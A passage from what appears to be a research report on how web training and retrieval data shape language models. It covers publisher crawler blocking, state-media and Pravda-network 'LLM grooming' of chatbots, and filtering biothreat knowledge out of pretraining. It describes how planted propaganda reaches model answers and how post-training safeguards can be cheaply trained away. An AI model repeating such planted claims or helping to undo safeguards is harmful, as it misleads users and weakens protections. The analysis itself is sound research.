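Surveys of robots.txt may also make unreliable sites look more open than they are. Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues requested each site's homepage while posing as ClaudeBot, and 24.8% of reputable sites and 25.6% of misinformation sites refused to serve it. When they used the name of an older Anthropic crawler, 18.0% of reputable sites and 10.2% of misinformation sites refused. Hardly any of the misinformation sites that refused both crawlers had disallowed either one in robots.txt, so their security software may just be blocking unfamiliar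 bots.

It is harder to establish whether the skew reaches the training text. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that in FineWeb, a cleaned English dataset made from Common Crawl, the share of text from sites with strongly partisan audiences rose from 27.7% in 2020 to 31.0% in 2025. Their paper also reports increases of 54.6% for the left and 43.5% for the right, over a differently defined period. These figures are hard to reconcile, though both sets show an increase. The researchers don't claim that blocking caused the rise. They also found no decline in FineWeb's educational quality. The share of text that a model rated as educational rose from an average of 8.3% before 2022 to 9.7% since.

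A developer can correct for some of this by giving more weight to the reliable text that remains, or by buying a licence. A developer that does neither will use whatever is free, including state media, which usually care more about reaching readers than about being paid.

### What chatbots cite after a block

Chatbots rely more on what they can fetch than on their training text for recent news. In October and November 2025, the British think tank IPPR put 100 news queries to ChatGPT, Gemini, Perplexity and Google's AI Overviews, and analysed more than 2,500 links in the answers. According to IPPR's *Revealed* (2026), ChatGPT and Gemini never cited the BBC, Britain's most widely used and most trusted news source. ChatGPT cited the Guardian in 58% of its answers.

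IPPR attributes the BBC's absence partly to its efforts to block AI companies and notes that the Guardian has a licensing agreement. Comparing IPPR's results for ChatGPT with BuzzStream's list of crawler policies helps to judge that explanation.

| Outlet | What it blocks in robots.txt | Share of ChatGPT's answers citing it |
|---|---|---|
| The Guardian | Training crawlers only | 58% |
| The Independent | Nothing | Among the top three sources |
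| The Telegraph | Training and live-answer crawlers | 4% |
| GB News | Nothing | 3% |
| The Sun | Training crawlers, some live-answer crawlers | 1% |
| Daily Mail | Training and live-answer crawlers | 0% |
| BBC | Training and live-answer crawlers | 0% |

The two outlets near the top both let search crawlers in, and those that block them score between 0% and 4%, as one would expect if OpenAI's crawlers obey the file. GB News shows that an open site doesn't guarantee citations. The Guardian's licence with OpenAI doesn't fully explain its lead, because Google's Gemini, which the deal doesn't cover, cited the newspaper in 53% of its answers. The Guardian's site is large, free and open to search crawlers, and that alone might put it ahead.

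The audit was small, and another AI model wrote the queries. IPPR warns that the sources can change overnight. It also finished testing before OpenAI loosened its robots.txt rule for ChatGPT-User in December 2025, so the same queries might turn up the BBC today.

The BBC's block on Perplexity's crawlers had no such effect, and Perplexity cited the BBC in 36% of answers. Tobitt reports that the BBC was Perplexity's most-cited news source, although it had threatened to sue the company. Cloudflare has accused Perplexity of using "stealth, undeclared crawlers". Perplexity says it respects robots.txt and has changed its agreements with outside crawling companies so that they do too. If so, Perplexity may have got the BBC's pages through a supplier that the BBC had never named in its robots.txt file. The BBC's 52.5% share in AI Overviews is less surprising, since those use Google's ordinary search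 crawler.

An older test had similar results. In February 2025, researchers at Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism gave eight chatbots excerpts from news articles and asked them to name the headline, publisher, date and web address. Perplexity's paid version correctly identified nearly a third of 90 excerpts from articles it should not have been able to access, Columbia Journalism Review reported. The free version identified all ten excerpts from paywalled National Geographic articles, though the magazine blocks Perplexity and has no deal with it.

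The researchers chose excerpts whose source an ordinary Google search could find, so a chatbot could sometimes have named an article without opening it. The chatbots they tested are also long out of date. But one finding doesn't depend on the quality of the model. USA Today blocks ChatGPT's crawler, yet ChatGPT cited a copy of a USA Today article that Yahoo News had republished.

A licence didn't ensure accurate citation either. Hearst, which owns the San Francisco Chronicle, has a deal with OpenAI, and the newspaper allows OpenAI's search crawler. But ChatGPT identified one of the ten excerpts from the Chronicle.

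BuzzStream, which has a commercial interest in the subject, makes the boldest claim that blocking fails. Its *Do News Publishers That Block AI Crawlers Get Cited Less Often* reports that about 70% of the news citations it collected from ChatGPT came from sites that block OpenAI's live-answer crawlers. The broadcaster CNBC blocked all three OpenAI crawlers and still appeared 1,298 times.

The 70% figure doesn't show how blocking affects citations. If most large news sites block these crawlers, most citations could come from blocking sites even if blocking halved each site's citations. To measure the effect, BuzzStream would need to compare how often similar sites with and without blocks are cited, or follow the same site before and after a block. The data have other problems. BuzzStream gives exactly the same count, 5,362 citations, for sites that block OpenAI's training crawler and for sites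 that block Google's. It also describes 70.6% in one place as the share of blocking sites that get cited, and in another as the share of cited sites that block, which are different quantities.

There are several possible explanations for CNBC's citations. BuzzStream suggests that chatbots sometimes work from the titles and snippets in search results without opening the page. A publisher can also license its articles to an AI company and leave the block in its robots.txt file. ChatGPT-User may open a page regardless of the file, and some crawlers disobey it.

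For *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives*, Kim, Bock and colleagues (2025) recorded 40 days of traffic to 36 websites run by their institution, Duke University. To test whether crawlers obey robots.txt, they put up three increasingly strict versions of the file in turn on one busy site, for two weeks each. Compliance fell as the rules became stricter. Crawlers that collect data for search-engine marketing obeyed most often, ordinary search-engine crawlers were among the least obedient, and AI assistants and training crawlers were in between. Some crawlers, including those for AI search, rarely checked the file.

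Kim and colleagues could identify a crawler only by the name it gave, and they found signs that some visitors used the names of well-behaved crawlers, so impostors account for some of the violations in their logs. In a smaller study they cite, seven AI crawlers visited a test site. The six whose operators had promised to respect robots.txt did so. ByteDance, which owns TikTok, had made no such promise, and its crawler ignored the file. A robots.txt block seems to work fairly well against the large American developers' training crawlers, which matter most for the models' weights. It works much less reliably against the many other programs that fetch pages for live answers.

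### Paywalls and retold stories

In *AI News Audit* (2026), Bridgman and Owen of McGill University tested what happens to paywalled news. They asked ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok about 140 Canadian articles from February 2026, with web search switched on, and checked whether each answer contained the article's distinctive reporting, such as its particular events, people and findings. No Canadian news organisation had a licensing deal with a major AI company at the time.

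The chatbot answers covered distinctive reporting from 64% of paywalled articles and 70% of free ones. Bridgman and Owen think the chatbot could cover paywalled stories mainly because several outlets carry the same story, so it finds a free version. In some cases it cited a paywalled address directly and reproduced long passages, which suggests that the software got past the paywall. Such copying was rare. When asked plain questions about a topic, the chatbot reproduced text word for word in 1.6% of answers and gave partial coverage in other words in 56.8%.

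"Covered" is a generous standard, because an answer counts even if it includes only some of an article's distinctive findings. A language model graded the answers. About half of the covered answers also differed from the article on some point, though this would also happen if an answer followed another outlet's different account. The study has no data on which sites blocked crawlers, so it tests the effect of paywalls, not robots.txt.

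Bridgman and Owen also asked the chatbots about 2,267 Canadian news stories with web search switched off, so the models could draw only on their training. The models showed at least partial knowledge in 74% of answers about events before their training cutoffs. That figure overstates what they had learned, because the cheaper ChatGPT model also seemed to have some knowledge of 72% of the stories after its cutoff by making up plausible details. For example, when asked about a water crisis in Calgary that began with a burst main, it described flash floods.

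Accuracy is a better guide to what the training text contained. The companies' best models were accurate in 48% of their knowledgeable answers about earlier events and 7% of those about later ones, so it must have included a lot of Canadian news. That news need not have come from the publishers' own sites, because the researchers chose stories that many outlets had covered, the kind that wire services, Wikipedia and blogs repeat.

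A paper with an exclusive is in a stronger position, at least for a while. On the day the *Courier* reveals the port contract, a chatbot that can't open the paper's site can't find the story anywhere else. By the next morning, other outlets will probably have retold it, with or without credit to the *Courier*.

### What blocking costs the publisher

Publishers that block AI crawlers may also lose readers, which affects how long they keep blocking. *Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI* (Zhao and Berman, 2026) studied 30 newspaper publishers, 24 of which eventually blocked AI crawlers in robots.txt. Because publishers blocked at different times from mid-2023 onwards, the researchers could compare the change in a publisher's weekly visits after a block with the change at publishers that had not yet blocked or never did.

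In the April 2026 version of their paper, Zhao and Berman estimate that visits fell by about 7% within six weeks of a block. Three sources of traffic data give similar estimates, but only the one from the analytics firm SimilarWeb is clearly below zero. The most relevant source is a panel of American households, because it records people and not bots, and its plausible effects range from a fall of about 14% to a rise of about 2%. After roughly 20 weeks, the SimilarWeb estimate is also indistinguishable from zero. They found no fall among publishers ranked 101st to 500th by traffic.

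The researchers think that chatbots mentioned publishers less after they blocked the crawlers, so fewer people thought to visit their sites. The timing makes this doubtful. Blocking a training crawler can't change a model that already exists, and a new model takes months to arrive. Any drop in mentions within six weeks could therefore come only from live search, and chatbots sent publishers few visitors before the study's main period ended in May 2024. The researchers checked that traffic wasn't already falling before the blocks and that most publishers changed nothing else in their robots.txt files, but something else the blocking publishers did at the time may still explain the fall.

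Chatbots now answer far more news questions than they did in early 2024, so the effect today could be larger or smaller. Some publishers removed their blocks in 2024, and a publisher that believes the 7% figure has a reason to do the same.

### What exclusion costs the model

A block stops future crawling, but datasets keep old copies. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti sampled FineWeb-Edu, the part of FineWeb with the most educational text, and found that over 20% of the text collected before 2024 came from pages that their sites had closed to Common Crawl by August 2025. A developer that wants to respect later opt-outs has to delete text it has already collected, as the open Swiss project does. For *Apertus* (2025), its earlier model, the developers removed text collected as far back as 2013 if the site's robots.txt file blocked it in January 2025. They kept the text if they couldn't find a file.

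Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025) measured how deleting blocked sites from training data affects a model's performance in *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?* They trained models of 1.5 billion weights from scratch on 100 billion tokens each. One model learned from the full FineWeb-Edu dataset. Another learned from a version that left out every site that blocked AI crawlers in January 2025, which had 8% fewer tokens. The data for a third also excluded 1,158 news publishers, whether or not they had opted out, which removed roughly another 4%.

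| Training text | General knowledge, average of ten tests | Questions about New York Times articles |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 42.5% | 28.9% |
| Without opted-out sites | 42.8% | 27.5% |
| Without opted-out sites or listed news publishers | 42.6% | 27.3% |

The model's general knowledge didn't suffer. Even without the news publishers' articles, it did no worse on questions about political claims or about facts that change over time. It did noticeably worse on facts from tables and lists, and on statements that someone had altered to mislead a model. Fan and colleagues suggest that newspaper articles help models resist false claims, but the experiment doesn't isolate that effect.

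Copies on other sites help explain why removing newspapers had so little effect. The researchers searched both datasets for documents that shared a run of 50 consecutive tokens with text from the New York Times site. The share of such documents fell only from 0.354% to 0.267%. The filter removed pages at the newspaper's own address, but many of the remaining matches were articles that other sites had republished.

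Fan and colleagues also conclude, on thin evidence, that the filtered model lost specific knowledge from New York Times articles (last column of the table). The test had 1,000 questions, so the drop from 28.9% to 27.5% is 14 questions, which could be due to chance. In another run, the researchers added all the opted-out text back for the last tenth of training, and the score was 26.9%, lower than with no opted-out text at all. The filtered model did reproduce slightly shorter stretches of the articles word for word, which is what a publisher worried about copying would want.

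The evidence of a loss is stronger in medicine. The researchers took a filtered model already trained on 1.6 trillion tokens and trained it on 100 billion more, with or without medical sites that had opted out. With the medical sites, its score rose from 61.4% to 63.0% on questions from biomedical research papers, and from 44.5% to 46.9% on a test of public health and science. Adding opted-out news sites back made no consistent difference to scores on tests of current events. In a shorter version of the experiment, the medical text didn't improve the score on the research questions and only slightly improved the score on the other test, so the benefit may depend on how much the model has already learned.

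The difference between news and medicine may arise because a model can learn blocked information from other sites that repeat it. Dozens of sites retell a minister's resignation, but few people rewrite the details of a clinical trial for a general audience. The experiment doesn't measure the effect of journals that were behind a paywall from the start, because all the sites in it had let crawlers in at some point.

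The models were also tiny by current standards, and Fan and colleagues leave open whether the losses grow with model size. The losses might grow because a larger model remembers more of what only a few pages report, so it could lose more when those pages disappear. On the same New York Times questions, Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models scored 24.4% with half a billion weights and 36.4% with seven billion.

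## How state-controlled media reaches models through their training text

State-controlled outlets often leave their pages free and open, so a model trained on the open web can pick up a government's account of events even if that government has no power over the developer.

Eddie Yang and Margaret Roberts looked for this effect in their 2021 paper, *Censorship of Online Encyclopedias*. They compared word embeddings trained on Baidu Baike, a Chinese company's online encyclopedia, with embeddings trained on Chinese-language Wikipedia, which China blocks. Word embeddings represent each word as a list of numbers based on the words that appear near it. Terms such as "democracy" and "freedom" had different associations depending on the encyclopedia. The two encyclopedias also have different authors, so the comparison couldn't isolate the effect of censorship.

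### State wording in Chinese training text

Yang and Roberts later joined a larger team that published *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) in *Nature* in May 2026. Its six studies traced state-coordinated media, meaning news text that a government has scripted or selected, from the web into models' answers. The team began with two sets of Chinese articles: about 530,000 from newspapers, which earlier research had linked to government scripts, and about 199,000 from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping Thought.

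The researchers then searched the Chinese part of CulturaX, an open training dataset made from Common Crawl, for documents that shared many five-word sequences with those articles. They found 3.1 million such documents, or 1.64% of the total. Documents about football or the weather matched at about that rate, but documents that named political leaders or institutions matched at rates between 3% and 24%, depending on the keyword.

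Most matched pages shared only some passages with a state article, and just 12% came from a known government or news site. Two assistants checked pairs just above the cut-off. One judged that 86% of them involved copying, and the other 95%. Official phrases seem to spread from page to page, and the matches could include a blogger who quotes a slogan to attack it. The count is therefore a better measure of how widely state wording has spread than of how much pro-government argument the dataset contains.

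It also suggests that blocking a list of websites would be a poor filter. A developer that excluded every known Chinese government and news site would still keep most of the matching documents, just as removing the New York Times site from FineWeb-Edu left many copies of the newspaper's articles in the dataset.

Waight and colleagues could not inspect the training text of commercial models, so they tested what the models had memorised. They picked 1,000 20-word phrases typical of state-coordinated media and about as many typical of other Chinese web text. Then they gave five OpenAI and Anthropic models the first half of each phrase. The models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the state-media phrases nearly word for word, a rate at least as high as for the other phrases.

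The result is good evidence that the models had seen this wording often, but it doesn't establish where they saw it or whether it changed their answers. The researchers found that the state phrases had more varied endings in a sample of web text, which counts against the possibility that official Chinese is so formulaic that a model can guess an ending it hasn't seen. With a stricter definition of a near copy, the completion rate fell by about half.

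### Training a model on scripted news

To find out whether state text changes a model's answers, Waight and colleagues trained one on it. They used Llama 2 13B, an open-weight model from Meta that had seen very little Chinese, and continued its pretraining separately on three sets of Chinese documents:

- news articles that the government had scripted
- unscripted articles from state-controlled newspapers, matched to the scripted ones by broad topic, year and length
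- general web pages from CulturaX, without the documents that resembled state-coordinated media

Each version then received the same short post-training, almost entirely in English, so that it could answer questions. The researchers asked 144 questions about China in Chinese, and GPT-4o judged whether each answer was more favourable to the Chinese government than the answer from a Llama model without the extra Chinese text. After training on 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave the more favourable answer almost 80% of the time. The software read at most 512 tokens of each article, so the articles supplied no more than about 3.3 million tokens.

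All three kinds of text made the answers more favourable, so some of the shift came from learning Chinese text in general. The scripted news had the strongest effect, even compared with other state-controlled news on similar topics. The original model and the one trained on web pages both said yes when asked whether China is an autocracy. A model trained on 64,000 scripted articles replied that China is a democratic country. The contrast wasn't always this sharp, since the model trained on web pages also called Chinese local elections fair and just.

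The 80% figure counts how often the answer became more favorable to the government, regardless of how much, so slightly more positive wording counts the same as a reversed answer.

Of the six studies, only this one is a controlled experiment on training text. The researchers chose the text each copy of the model was trained on and kept the rest of the procedure the same, so differences between the copies must come from that text. Researchers in the other five studies used existing datasets and models, so they could only look for patterns that state media would explain.

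The experiment can't establish how much state media has influenced ChatGPT or Claude. Waight and colleagues don't know how closely their procedure resembles commercial training, and they point out one difference that probably exaggerates the effect. Text used late in training tends to influence a model more, and they trained Llama on the state articles last. Commercial models are trained on such text mixed with trillions of other tokens, then go through far more post-training. The effect was already weaker when the researchers translated the post-training examples into Chinese. But they got similar results with a newer model, Llama 3.1 8B, so the effect isn't limited to one model.

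### The same question in Chinese and in English

The influence on Llama was strongest when the questions were in Chinese and weaker in other languages, though it carried over to traditional Chinese and Japanese, which share many written characters with the simplified Chinese of the training articles. If commercial models were trained on the same material, they should also describe China's government more favorably in Chinese than in English.

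Waight and colleagues tested this prediction on GPT-3.5 in a preregistered experiment. They asked each question in both languages and translated the answers so that nine research assistants could compare them without knowing which language each prompt was in. For questions about China, the research assistants judged the answer to the Chinese prompt more favourable 75.3% of the time. For questions about other subjects, the figure was 52.8%, close to chance.

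In a larger test, language models judged the answers. The Chinese prompt produced the more favourable answer about China in 72.6% of comparisons for GPT-3.5, 84.0% for GPT-4o, 68.8% for Claude Sonnet and 88.2% for Claude Opus. All four were versions from 2024 or earlier. The gap was wider for the larger model in each family.

These results show that the language of the question matters, but not why. People who write in Chinese may think better of China than people who write in English, without any prompting from the state. Censorship, which is also state influence, may have removed criticism from the Chinese web. Developers may do more post-training in English, or a model may adjust its answer to the likely reader. Several models were also more favorable to Russia and North Korea in Chinese, which national pride wouldn't explain but friendly coverage in Chinese state media might.

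The researchers then repeated the comparison with questions from real people. They took 822 prompts that mentioned Xi Jinping or the Chinese Communist Party from WildChat, a collection of conversations with ChatGPT, and 130 from two Chinese question-and-answer sites. Every model again answered more favourably in Chinese.

The team estimated that only 1.7% of the Chinese-language conversations in WildChat began with a prompt about Chinese politics. About half of those prompts were requests for a piece of writing, such as a school essay, and 30% were requests for information or an opinion. The essays may matter more, since a student who hands one in passes the model's wording on to other readers.

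### Press freedom in 37 countries

In the last study, Waight and colleagues looked for the same pattern outside China. They chose 37 countries that are each home to at least 70% of the speakers of their national language, because a government there has more influence over what the web contains in that language. They asked four models about each country, its institutions and its leaders, in English and in the national language. In countries with less press freedom, as ranked by Reporters Without Borders, the answer in the national language was more likely to favour the government than the answer in English. In the countries with the freest press, the two answers differed little or the English one was more favourable.

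A correlation across countries could have many causes. Only ten of the 37 countries fall into the two least free categories, and they include Turkmenistan and Tajikistan, whose languages have little text online. One possible cause is that a model may write blander, more polite answers in a language it knows less well. To check this, the researchers asked about the United States and China in the same languages. The pattern mostly disappeared, so general politeness is an unlikely explanation. They also got similar results when they used Spanish instead of English as the comparison language. Questions about individual leaders showed much smaller differences than questions about countries and institutions.

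Waight and colleagues accept that each of the six studies has other possible explanations, and argue that state influence through training text is the only one that fits all six. Their argument is persuasive about the direction of the effect, but its size is unknown because nobody has trained a large commercial model with and without state media and compared the two. Direct control appears to have a stronger effect. DeepSeek-R1, whose developer must follow Chinese rules, gave answers more favourable to China than GPT-4o's on 99% of the questions.

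The models in these tests are now old, so Waight and colleagues repeated the memorisation, language and cross-country tests on newer ones for their companion website. Every newer model still gave more pro-government answers about China in Chinese than in English. Across 38 countries, lower press freedom went with more favourable answers in the national language (a correlation of −0.89, where −1 is a perfect inverse relationship). The newer models also completed far more of the state phrases, but they completed more of the ordinary web phrases too, so the increase may just reflect better memorisation overall. These results make it unlikely that the pattern was a quirk of early chatbots, but they don't add to the evidence about its cause, because the team didn't run a new training experiment.

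### Which languages depend most on state media

Chinese has an enormous amount of other text to dilute the state's, which smaller languages lack. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (Li, Haider and colleagues, 2026) extracted 118 million state media articles in 114 languages from two open training datasets, FineWeb and its multilingual counterpart. It identified the articles by web address, using a database that rates how much each government controls its outlets.

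Their definition of state media includes independent public broadcasters such as the BBC, so a high share of state media doesn't always mean a high share of propaganda. The last column below multiplies their two figures to give the share of all pages that comes from state-controlled outlets.

| Language | Pages from state media | Portion of those from controlled outlets | Controlled outlets' share of all pages |
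|---|---|---|---|
| Uyghur | 17.8% | 58.5% | 10.4% |
| Belarusian | 7.8% | 59.9% | 4.7% |
| Norwegian Nynorsk | 7.7% | 0% | 0% |
| Serbian (Latin script) | 7.0% | 95.5% | 6.7% |
| Khmer | 6.8% | 85.1% | 5.8% |
| Arabic | 5.3% | 83.3% | 4.4% |

State media supply only 0.2% of Chinese-language pages, far below the 1.64% that matched state wording in CulturaX. The two studies used different datasets, and Li and colleagues counted only pages on the outlets' own sites, while Waight's team also counted copied passages elsewhere. The shares in the table may therefore understate how much state wording the training text contains in those languages.

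Between 2013 and 2025, the controlled outlets' share of English state media pages rose from 39% to 93%, mostly because independent public broadcasters largely dropped out of the data. Over the same period, state media as a whole shrank from 0.36% to 0.19% of English pages. Multiplying these figures suggests that controlled outlets rose only from about 0.14% to 0.18% of English pages, while independent public broadcasters fell from about 0.22% to 0.01%. Li and colleagues attribute the sharp change after mid-2024 to publishers that opted out of crawling.

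Media rated "controlled" isn't necessarily hostile to the West. The United States is the largest source of English state media, and the database moved Voice of America's parent agency from independent to controlled in 2025. Li and colleagues applied the 2025 ratings to every year, but the controlled share still rises with the 2022 ratings, from 33% to 82%.

State media can also reach a model through retrieval. Li and colleagues gave four models articles to read, then asked them which country each of 251 disputed territories belongs to, using the languages of the countries involved. When all the articles came from the country whose language the question was in, the models' answers moved towards that country's claim. The effect was strongest with articles that the country's outlets had written in English for foreigners. On Crimea, Russian outlets write that the peninsula "rejoined Russia",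 while Ukrainian ones write that Russia annexed it.

Giving the model articles from all the claimants made its answers more consistent between languages, but also made them agree least with Wikipedia, the study's answer key. Using Wikipedia this way may make state media look less accurate than it is, because Wikipedia's position on disputed territory is itself one source's judgement. The study also used older models, such as GPT-4o, which had to use the articles they received. A current chatbot that can search could look for other sources.

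### The Pravda network

Most state media exist to influence people, and their effect on models is probably a by-product. The Pravda network's effect on models may be intentional. This Moscow-based group of about 150 websites republishes material from Russian state media, officials and pro-Kremlin influencers, and it put out more than 3.6 million articles in 2024, according to the Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia exploits AI training data to spread propaganda via chatbots*. Few people seem to read the sites. The technology news site The Decoder reported that one of them had fewer than 1,000 visitors a day.

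If hardly anyone visits the sites, they may be meant for machines to read. According to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025), the American Sunlight Project, a group that studies disinformation, argued in February 2025 that the network seemed to be aimed at chatbots. The group called this tactic "LLM (large language model) grooming". The evidence of intent is circumstantial, because a network that is paid by the article or trying to rank higher in search results might behave the same way.

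In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, reported that the tactic was working. It had tested ten chatbots on 15 false stories spread by the network, and the chatbots repeated the stories about a third of the time.

Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues disputed this in *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (2025). They objected that NewsGuard had not released its full set of prompts, had used obscure questions designed to get past the chatbots' safeguards, and had counted some answers that flagged a story as disinformation. In their own test, run from Manchester and Bern, they gave four chatbots 13 prompts repeatedly. Of the 416 answers, 5% supported a false claim and 8% cited a Pravda site, usually with a warning that the claim was unverified or came from a disinformation source.

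Almost all the citations followed narrow questions about details that mainstream outlets had not covered, so the researchers blame data voids (topics with few good sources). In the *Courier* example, a void can arise if the newspaper blocks search crawlers and nobody else has retold its story. A chatbot that searches for the port contract may then find only the ministry's articles and repeat the ministry's version, whether or not the ministry meant to influence chatbots.

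The sample was only 13 prompts, and repeating them does not make it larger. The argument has a larger weakness. Alyukov and colleagues reason that successful grooming would make Pravda sites appear in answers to all sorts of questions, but someone who wanted to influence chatbots would do best to concentrate on topics that nobody else covers. *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025), an investigation for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, describes grooming as an attempt to target these gaps, known as data voids. Alyukov's team also concedes that someone can create a void artificially. Both the grooming and data-void explanations therefore predict Pravda links in answers to obscure questions.

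### What larger tests found

Later tests found different rates of chatbots repeating Russian claims, largely because they used different questions. For *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), the Global Disinformation Index chose topics with little or no mainstream coverage. Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large repeated contested or false claims from Kremlin-aligned sites in about 70% of answers. The choice of topics makes this close to a worst case, and counting contested claims is a looser standard than counting only false ones.

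*Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?* (Greene and Shapiro, 2026) describes a much larger test, with 6,000 questions and nearly 90,000 answers from five leading models. Fewer than 10% of the answers agreed with Kremlin narratives, even when the questions came from Russian propaganda. The rate was lower still for questions drawn from ordinary news about Ukraine. The models sometimes cited Pravda sites but cited reliable news far more often. These figures better reflect what a typical user sees, while the 70% figure shows how badly chatbots can do on a topic that suits propagandists.

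The language of the question may matter more than the Pravda network does. *LLM grooming, measured* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies, 2026), a report for a NATO-accredited research centre in Riga, examined 18,263 answers from four AI search assistants about Latvia's 2026 election. Of the answers in Russian, 34.6% cited a source that a hostile state owned or influenced, compared with 9.8% of those in English and 4.0% of those in Latvian. Pravda sites made up 1% of these citations. Most of the rest were openly Russian state media and institutions, though the assistants rarely identified them as such.

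The Riga findings don't fit either side of the dispute very well. Hostile citations didn't become more common as the election approached, which counts against a coordinated campaign. But they appeared most often on well-documented topics, where better sources existed, so data voids can't explain them either. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues blame the way the assistants choose sources. An assistant searching in Russian will find a lot of Russian state media because Russia produces so much of it. The answers were generally factual, so citing a state outlet is a weaker sign of harm than repeating a falsehood.

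Nearly all of this evidence concerns what chatbots find and cite, not what their models learned in training. A link to a Pravda page shows that the chatbot retrieved the page, but its model may have learned nothing from the network's articles. To test whether the model did learn from them, researchers would have to switch web search off, or train similar models with and without the articles. The Llama experiment makes it plausible that a large body of repetitive text could shift a model's answers, but nobody has shown that Pravda's articles have done so.

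Some developers filter their training text without waiting for proof. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a model for European languages whose developers removed the Pravda network and websites under EU sanctions from its training text. They also filtered Russian-language pages by topic, reasoning that Russian law suppresses other views on those topics and leaves mostly the state's position. A topic filter can catch copied passages that a list of web addresses would miss, but it may also remove independent Russian journalism on the same topics.

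## Experiments that leave dangerous knowledge out of training

The evidence on data filtering is stronger for dangerous scientific knowledge than for propaganda, because researchers have trained pairs of models that differ only in whether their training text covered a subject. Most of these experiments concern open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, run and train further. A company that runs a model on its own servers can block outputs and watch for misuse. Once the weights are public, a user can run the model without the blocking software and train away its refusals, but will find it harder to get the model to produce knowledge it never learned.

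### Keeping a model ignorant of biological threats

In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained several language models from scratch, with and without text relevant to biological weapons. They tested the models on WMDP-Bio, a public set of multiple-choice questions that specialists wrote about subjects such as virology and genetic engineering. The questions are harmless in themselves and serve as a proxy for more dangerous knowledge, which the researchers did not test directly.

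The filter has two stages. The first checks each document against a list of keywords, such as "pathogen", that another language model compiled from 24,453 documents on the same subjects. Any document with at least two of the keywords goes to a classifier, a small model trained to tell threat-related biology from ordinary biology, which determines whether to remove it. The keyword check takes little computation and clears more than 90% of documents, so running the classifier on the rest took less than 1% of the computation used for training.

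For most of the training text, though, the researchers skipped the classifier and removed everything the keyword list caught, which was 8.42% of pretraining documents. They preferred to remove too much rather than too little. They used the classifier for only one version of the model, on the last 50 billion tokens, where it classified nearly half of what the keyword list had caught as acceptable and so cut the share removed from 9.36% to 4.96%.

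Each model had 6.9 billion weights and trained on 550 billion tokens. Training for the filtered models repeated a little of their text to reach the same total, so a shorter run can't explain why they learned less.

A multiple-choice test can overstate a model's knowledge. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on WMDP-Bio, compared with 25% for random guessing. The researchers therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also used a fill-in version, which measures the probability the model assigns to each answer without showing it the alternatives.

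The filtered models scored at about chance on the fill-in test. They scored lower on the multiple-choice test than the unfiltered model but higher than models treated with Circuit Breaking, a post-training method that disrupts how a model processes harmful text. Filtering did not clearly lower scores on tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading.

These models are small by current standards, and the main *K2-Horizon* collection has 40 times as many tokens as their training data. O'Brien and colleagues stopped training once the unfiltered model could answer about half of the WMDP-Bio questions, and they did not train the models to hold a conversation. The experiment is solid evidence that a filter can keep a small model from learning a fairly narrow scientific subject. A much larger model might learn more from the few relevant passages that a filter misses.

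### How long the ignorance lasts

Tamper resistance is how much further training it takes to restore what a developer removed. O'Brien and colleagues measured it by training their models on text about the withheld subject for up to 10,000 steps (rounds of adjustments to the weights) and about 300 million tokens. In earlier studies, post-training safeguards had usually failed within a few hundred steps. The filtered models resisted tampering more than ten times as long as models protected by the post-training methods the team used for comparison.

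After more training on unrelated Wikipedia articles, the models with Circuit Breaking soon began answering the biology questions again, although they hadn't learned the answers from the articles. Circuit Breaking had apparently hidden the knowledge, and even unrelated changes to the weights could expose it. The filtered models' scores didn't change because they had no hidden knowledge to expose.

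O'Brien and colleagues concede that 300 million tokens is not a large amount. Anyone who can run 100 steps of training can probably run several thousand. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate that the computing would now cost less than $100 for someone who already has suitable text.

That assumption matters because WMDP's documents and questions cost more than $200,000, and truly hazardous material would presumably take more expertise to assemble. The protection therefore depends mostly on how hard the withheld text is to obtain, so it should be stronger for rare, specialised work than for text a person can download in an afternoon.

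### When a document supplies the missing knowledge

However carefully developers choose which documents to filter out, a model can still use the missing information when a user supplies it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 new questions from the abstracts of biology papers, with help from a Claude model. They asked each question twice, once on its own and once with the abstract. The filtered models did well with the abstract because they could still understand facts they hadn't learned in training, just as a chatbot that never saw the *Courier*'s article can explain the port contract once a user pastes the article in.

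Circuit Breaking did better here because it disrupts how the model processes the subject, wherever the information comes from. Models trained with it often failed to answer even when the prompt contained the answer. Combining it with filtering gave better protection overall than either method alone. But no model's protection held when the model was trained further on the subject and also given a document containing the answer.

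The researchers argue that this limit may matter less than it seems, because anyone can find a dangerous fact without the model's help if a search engine can find it. This argument is convincing for a single fact, but less so for a procedure scattered across dozens of papers, because a model could save a novice a lot of work by finding and explaining the pieces.

The experiment doesn't settle how well a filtered model would do at that. Each abstract contained the answer to its question, so the model only had to find it in one passage. A model without the background knowledge might struggle to combine 20 papers or notice that one of them is wrong, or it might be able to look up the background as it goes.

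A company that keeps its weights private can make use of this limit. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that it could filter a subject out of the training data, then connect the model to a database on that subject only for users it trusts. With the database, a vaccine researcher would get useful answers that the same model couldn't give to users without access.

### Knowledge and behaviour

Filtering has worked less well on toxic text than on biology. Two other research teams removed toxic and other harmful material from training text and found that, after safety training, their models were sometimes easier to provoke into harmful answers than unfiltered ones. Both teams suggested that a model needs some understanding of harmful behaviour to avoid it. O'Brien and colleagues tested one team's models and found that filtering did not consistently make them more resistant to further training either.

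O'Brien and colleagues propose that this is true of behaviour but not of knowledge. A scientific fact is precise and only a small share of documents teach it, so a developer can remove those documents. Toxicity, compliance with harmful requests and adherence to a set of principles don't require precise knowledge. For example, a model can insult someone using words it learned from novels.

They offer this as speculation. The studies of toxicity and biology also used different models, filters and tests, any of which could explain some of the difference. If the explanation is right, filtering can keep a model from knowing a laboratory technique but will do little to make it refuse a request for help with one.

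### Removing words instead of documents

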